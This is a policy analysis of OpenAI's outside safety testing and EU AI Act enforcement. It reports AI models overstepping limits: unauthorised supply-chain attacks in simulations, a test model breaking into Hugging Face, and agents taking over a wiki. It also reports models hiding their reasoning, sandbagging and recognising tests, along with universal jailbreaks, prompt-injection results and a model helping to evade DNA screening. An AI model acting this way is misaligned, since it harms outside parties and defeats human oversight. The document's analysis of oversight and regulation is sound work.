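A toxicologist with a university job who spends ten hours a year on OpenAI projects does not depend on OpenAI for a living. Signing a non-disclosure agreement does not disqualify her, since Appendix 3.5 expects evaluators to protect confidential information. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, although some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. A small evaluation company that gets much of its income from OpenAI could be far more dependent than the toxicologist.

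Her weak point is her lack of control over the conclusions. In a footnote to its November 2025 post, OpenAI describes red teaming as a way to stress-test safeguards and "provide data for evaluation development". On that description, the toxicologist supplies attacks and observations, and OpenAI decides what they show about the model's risk. She may also struggle to demonstrate the information security that the appendix requires, and ten hours is far less than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example.

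The case against is stronger, because a member can be personally independent while working on an exercise that is not an independent evaluation. A group of members who chose their own methods, had several weeks and wrote their own report might well qualify. OpenAI can still count the network's ordinary work towards the AI Act's duty of adversarial testing, because that duty does not require independent testers.

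### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, tested the model before its release and described the work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and sent its final report on 13 November. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full capabilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

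SecureBio tested the model in several configurations. Some had all the safeguards that users would face. One had its biological classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, turned off. Another, which OpenAI did not release, had neither the classifiers nor the model's own trained refusals on biology. This last configuration is close to what the Code describes as the version with the fewest safety mitigations.

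The version without classifiers scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. Human experts scored 21.6%. The version without classifiers did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two other biology tests, and SecureBio found no clear jump in biological capability.

The most important finding came from a SecureBio test of whether the model would help someone evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. With the classifiers off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them before release. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion, which someone could then apply to the original sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that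 refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, but SecureBio argued that the model's own refusals still matter because attackers may get past the classifiers.

The case shows a risk in the Code's exemption for similarly safe models. One layer of GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards had become much weaker, but OpenAI could reasonably have argued from biology scores alone that the model was no more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra and needed no outside evaluation for this risk. A difference in safeguards can rule out the exemption, but only if the company knows about it.

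SecureBio took 15 weekdays from first access to final report, fewer than the 20 business days in the Code's example. It received the updated launch candidates on 6 November, which left one week to test them. That was long enough to find a serious weakness and check the correction, but a subtler problem might have taken longer. The Model Report should show the AI Office whether OpenAI relied on SecureBio to meet Appendix 3.5.

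Other outsiders tested the model too. Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it could carry out alone, according to the system card as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a test of whether the models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, could break into a realistic company network that had no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

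AISI published this result two weeks after the release, and the abstract does not give the testing dates, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had the result when it decided to release the model. The timing matters because OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

### What outsiders could not check, and where they disagreed

The sharpest criticism of OpenAI's outside testing concerns GPT-5.5. AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to produce forbidden cyberattack material in response to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article on the AI news site Transformer, reported that AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. The article concluded that the public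 had only "OpenAI's word" that the model was safe to release.

OpenAI replied that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Outsiders helped produce this evidence, but OpenAI ran the campaigns and reported the results, so the reply does not resolve Transformer's complaint that AISI was unable to verify them. Appendix 3.5 does not make clear whether outsiders must retest a model after a fix. SecureBio at least had a week to retest GPT-6.2 Astra after a fix.

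OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model, released on 3 September 2026, as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI set very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In an outside test, Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tried to hijack GPT-6 Astra with instructions hidden in material it was reading. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

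AISI got the opposite result on a related question when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unauthorised cyber activity. Several AI models, including ones involved in the Hugging Face incident, had already done so during evaluations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It did so in 29.2% of simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). In some, it created fake identities and put malicious code into open-source projects. AISI ran these tests before the model's release and published its report on 28 September.

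The two results do not strictly contradict each other. AISI simulated the whole environment with language models, while OpenAI added two planted services to an existing hacking benchmark. Both tests left out the cyber safeguards that ordinary users face. OpenAI also warned that a score of zero in its test did not show that the model would respect every boundary. Still, the results illustrate the expertise argument for outside evaluation, because a reader who saw only OpenAI's test would have thought the new model much less likely than the old one to attack systems without permission.

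Outsiders may find such problems harder to detect as models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI reported in its GPT-6 Astra card that the model could underperform undetected when instructed to, and was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) worries that this model may have held back on OpenAI's biology tests, and expects that monitoring the models' reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most. If he is right, chain-of-thought access will help outside evaluators less than it did with GPT-5, and they will need white-box access more. Charnock and colleagues found that no company gave them this access.

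## Enforcement since August 2026 and the Hugging Face incident

By early December 2026, the AI Office had asked OpenAI questions but had not opened a formal investigation. Some concerned outside evaluation, and others concerned an accident during OpenAI's own testing. The accident raised the harder problem of whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer has not yet released.

### The Commission's powers

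Until August 2026, the AI Office relied on companies to cooperate. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, had pointed out that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would then become mandatory, as the journalist Pisonero Hernández reported. The Act now gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, wherever they have their headquarters:

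- It can request documents and information, and can fine a company for refusing.
- It can evaluate a model itself if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to do this.
- It can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can impose a fine of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

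Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing an information request is enough by itself to incur a fine. In practice the Commission would probably repeat the request first, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The 3% limit exceeds the fixed €15 million limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

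The Commission's power to evaluate is the most relevant to outside testing because OpenAI would not choose the experts the Commission appointed. Under the Code, OpenAI chooses its own evaluators, and its contracts restrict what they publish.

The Commission has few people to do this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

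The staff can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people "working with" model providers. That phrase may cover an outside red-teamer who thinks a company has ignored a finding.

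Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". President Trump applied pressure in the other direction, accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

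### What the AI Office asked in August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler writes that each request was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

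Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv two days later. She said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and how developers respond to outside safety recommendations. It was also asking how developers protect their models from theft, by people or by AI, and how they monitor use after release.

The questions about outside evaluators address the main uncertainties about OpenAI's practice. A company can truthfully report that outsiders tested its model even if they had only four days to test it and saw only the public version. The Model Report should already give the AI Office such details, so asking about them again suggests that the office either found too little detail in the reports or wanted to compare companies on the same questions.

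It is less certain who received the safety questions. In August, Virkkunen named no companies and said the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. In October, she told a group of news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI very probably received the August questions on outside evaluation, but Inside IT did not distinguish those questions from other requests.

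Several accounts treat different information requests as one. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv gives the same figure for companies that had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and treats the safety questions separately. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many companies had to describe their outside testing.

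### The questions about specific incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over these incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information. But in the speech that accompanied the story, Virkkunen described requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", the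 same topics as in August.

Euronews may therefore have been partly describing the August requests, which were relevant to the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

By November the Commission was clearly asking about the incidents themselves. A spokesperson said its questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the report and adds that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters for outside evaluation because testers such as Apollo Research rely on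 reading a model's reasoning.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc dates the requests about the incidents to October, and nobody has published OpenAI's answers.

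### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". For that duty to cover the Hugging Face break-in, three things must be true:

1. At least one of the models involved was a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, as the Act defines the term.
2. The Act's exemption for research and testing did not apply.
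3. The break-in caused a kind of harm that the Act counts as a serious incident.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, however capable they are. Another article exempts research, testing and development before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service if the agent escapes from a test.

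An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the rules "in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but it does not show that the Act grants it. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and OpenAI did not supply a model to Hugging Face by losing control of it. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", but this does not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and the break-in was accidental. If every model involved was unreleased, Scannell has the better argument.

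However, one of the two models may already have been on the EU market. The legal experts in the Euronews report assumed that neither had reached it yet, but Stan's July article identified one of them as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, it was no longer a model used for research before release, and OpenAI had the same duties for it as for any other model on the market. OpenAI could reply that the version it was testing differed from the one it sold, but this argument would be weak under the Code, which treats versions with fewer safeguards as versions of the same model.

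The Code also supports a broader reading. Its Safety and Security chapter says providers should take appropriate measures throughout the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and the Act's preamble has similar language. OpenAI accepted this principle when it signed the Code. But a voluntary code cannot widen the definition in the Act, and the Commission can fine OpenAI only for breaching the Act. The lifecycle language therefore gives the AI Office good grounds to ask how OpenAI contains its tests, but weaker grounds to punish the company for a containment failure.

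The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, but damage to its systems could be serious harm to property, and a leak of personal data could breach data protection law. The Code is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events that signatories must report. Signatories normally have five days to submit the initial report.

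*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This seems right if Sol was on the market. The duty to report would then depend on the timing of a model's release, because the same break-in by an unreleased model alone might not be reportable, although it would be no less dangerous to Hugging Face. Virkkunen has nevertheless called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026).

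Despite the dispute, a provider must still have met its evaluation duties, including testing, by the time it places a model on the market, and the AI Office can then ask how it did so. This gives the Commission another way to deal with the incident. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incident could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission might, for instance, ask whether OpenAI took the break-in into account before it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

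This approach would also help with a timing problem. The break-in happened in July, when OpenAI's duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A case about what OpenAI did after 2 August would be easier to defend in court than one about the July test.

### What OpenAI filed

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in and also disclosed it publicly, according to Herbosch. Its report to the Office does not establish whether it was required to make one. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company can report a doubtful case without conceding that the Act required it to.

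A separate report concerns a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed it as a serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the episode met the Act's threshold, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission did not say when it received the report or which provision OpenAI had filed it under, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI acted without undue delay.

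Hennis also points out that the Code covers "near misses", a term that does not appear in the Act. Signatories must use information about near misses when they identify systemic risks, and may have to reassess their safety framework or update a Model Report after one. So even if the Hugging Face break-in fell short of a serious incident, OpenAI would still have to take it into account under the Code.

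### Testing without safeguards

Testing a model that refuses dangerous requests shows little about what an attacker could do with it after getting past the refusals. SecureBio, for example, needed a version without biological classifiers to find the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. But a model with good tools and few refusals can also do the most damage if it escapes the test environment.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, take account of the security risks of that access, and implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations. It does not specify how strongly the evaluations must be isolated.

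Isolating a model can make a test less informative. A test without internet access cannot measure how the model would use the internet, and a model may behave differently if it detects that the setting is artificial. AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra put no real open-source project at risk, but it left some doubt about whether the model would behave the same way outside a simulation.

How the Commission treats the Hugging Face case could change how companies test. If it punished OpenAI simply because a demanding test had revealed a dangerous ability, other developers would have reason to run easier tests. If it decided that the Act did not apply, EU supervision of containment would be weakest for unreleased models, which are often the most capable. Other laws would still apply, but a lawsuit comes only after the damage. According to Bot Mutiny, a non-profit has sued OpenAI over the break-in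 under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

It would make more sense for the AI Office to judge the containment and let companies make the tests as hard as they need to be. Its August questions fit this approach, since they cover both outside evaluators' access and the environments in which models run. OpenAI could cite the break-in as a reason to give outsiders less access to model versions without safeguards. But OpenAI's own staff were running the test that went wrong, so the AI Office would then have to decide whether the restriction was necessary for security.
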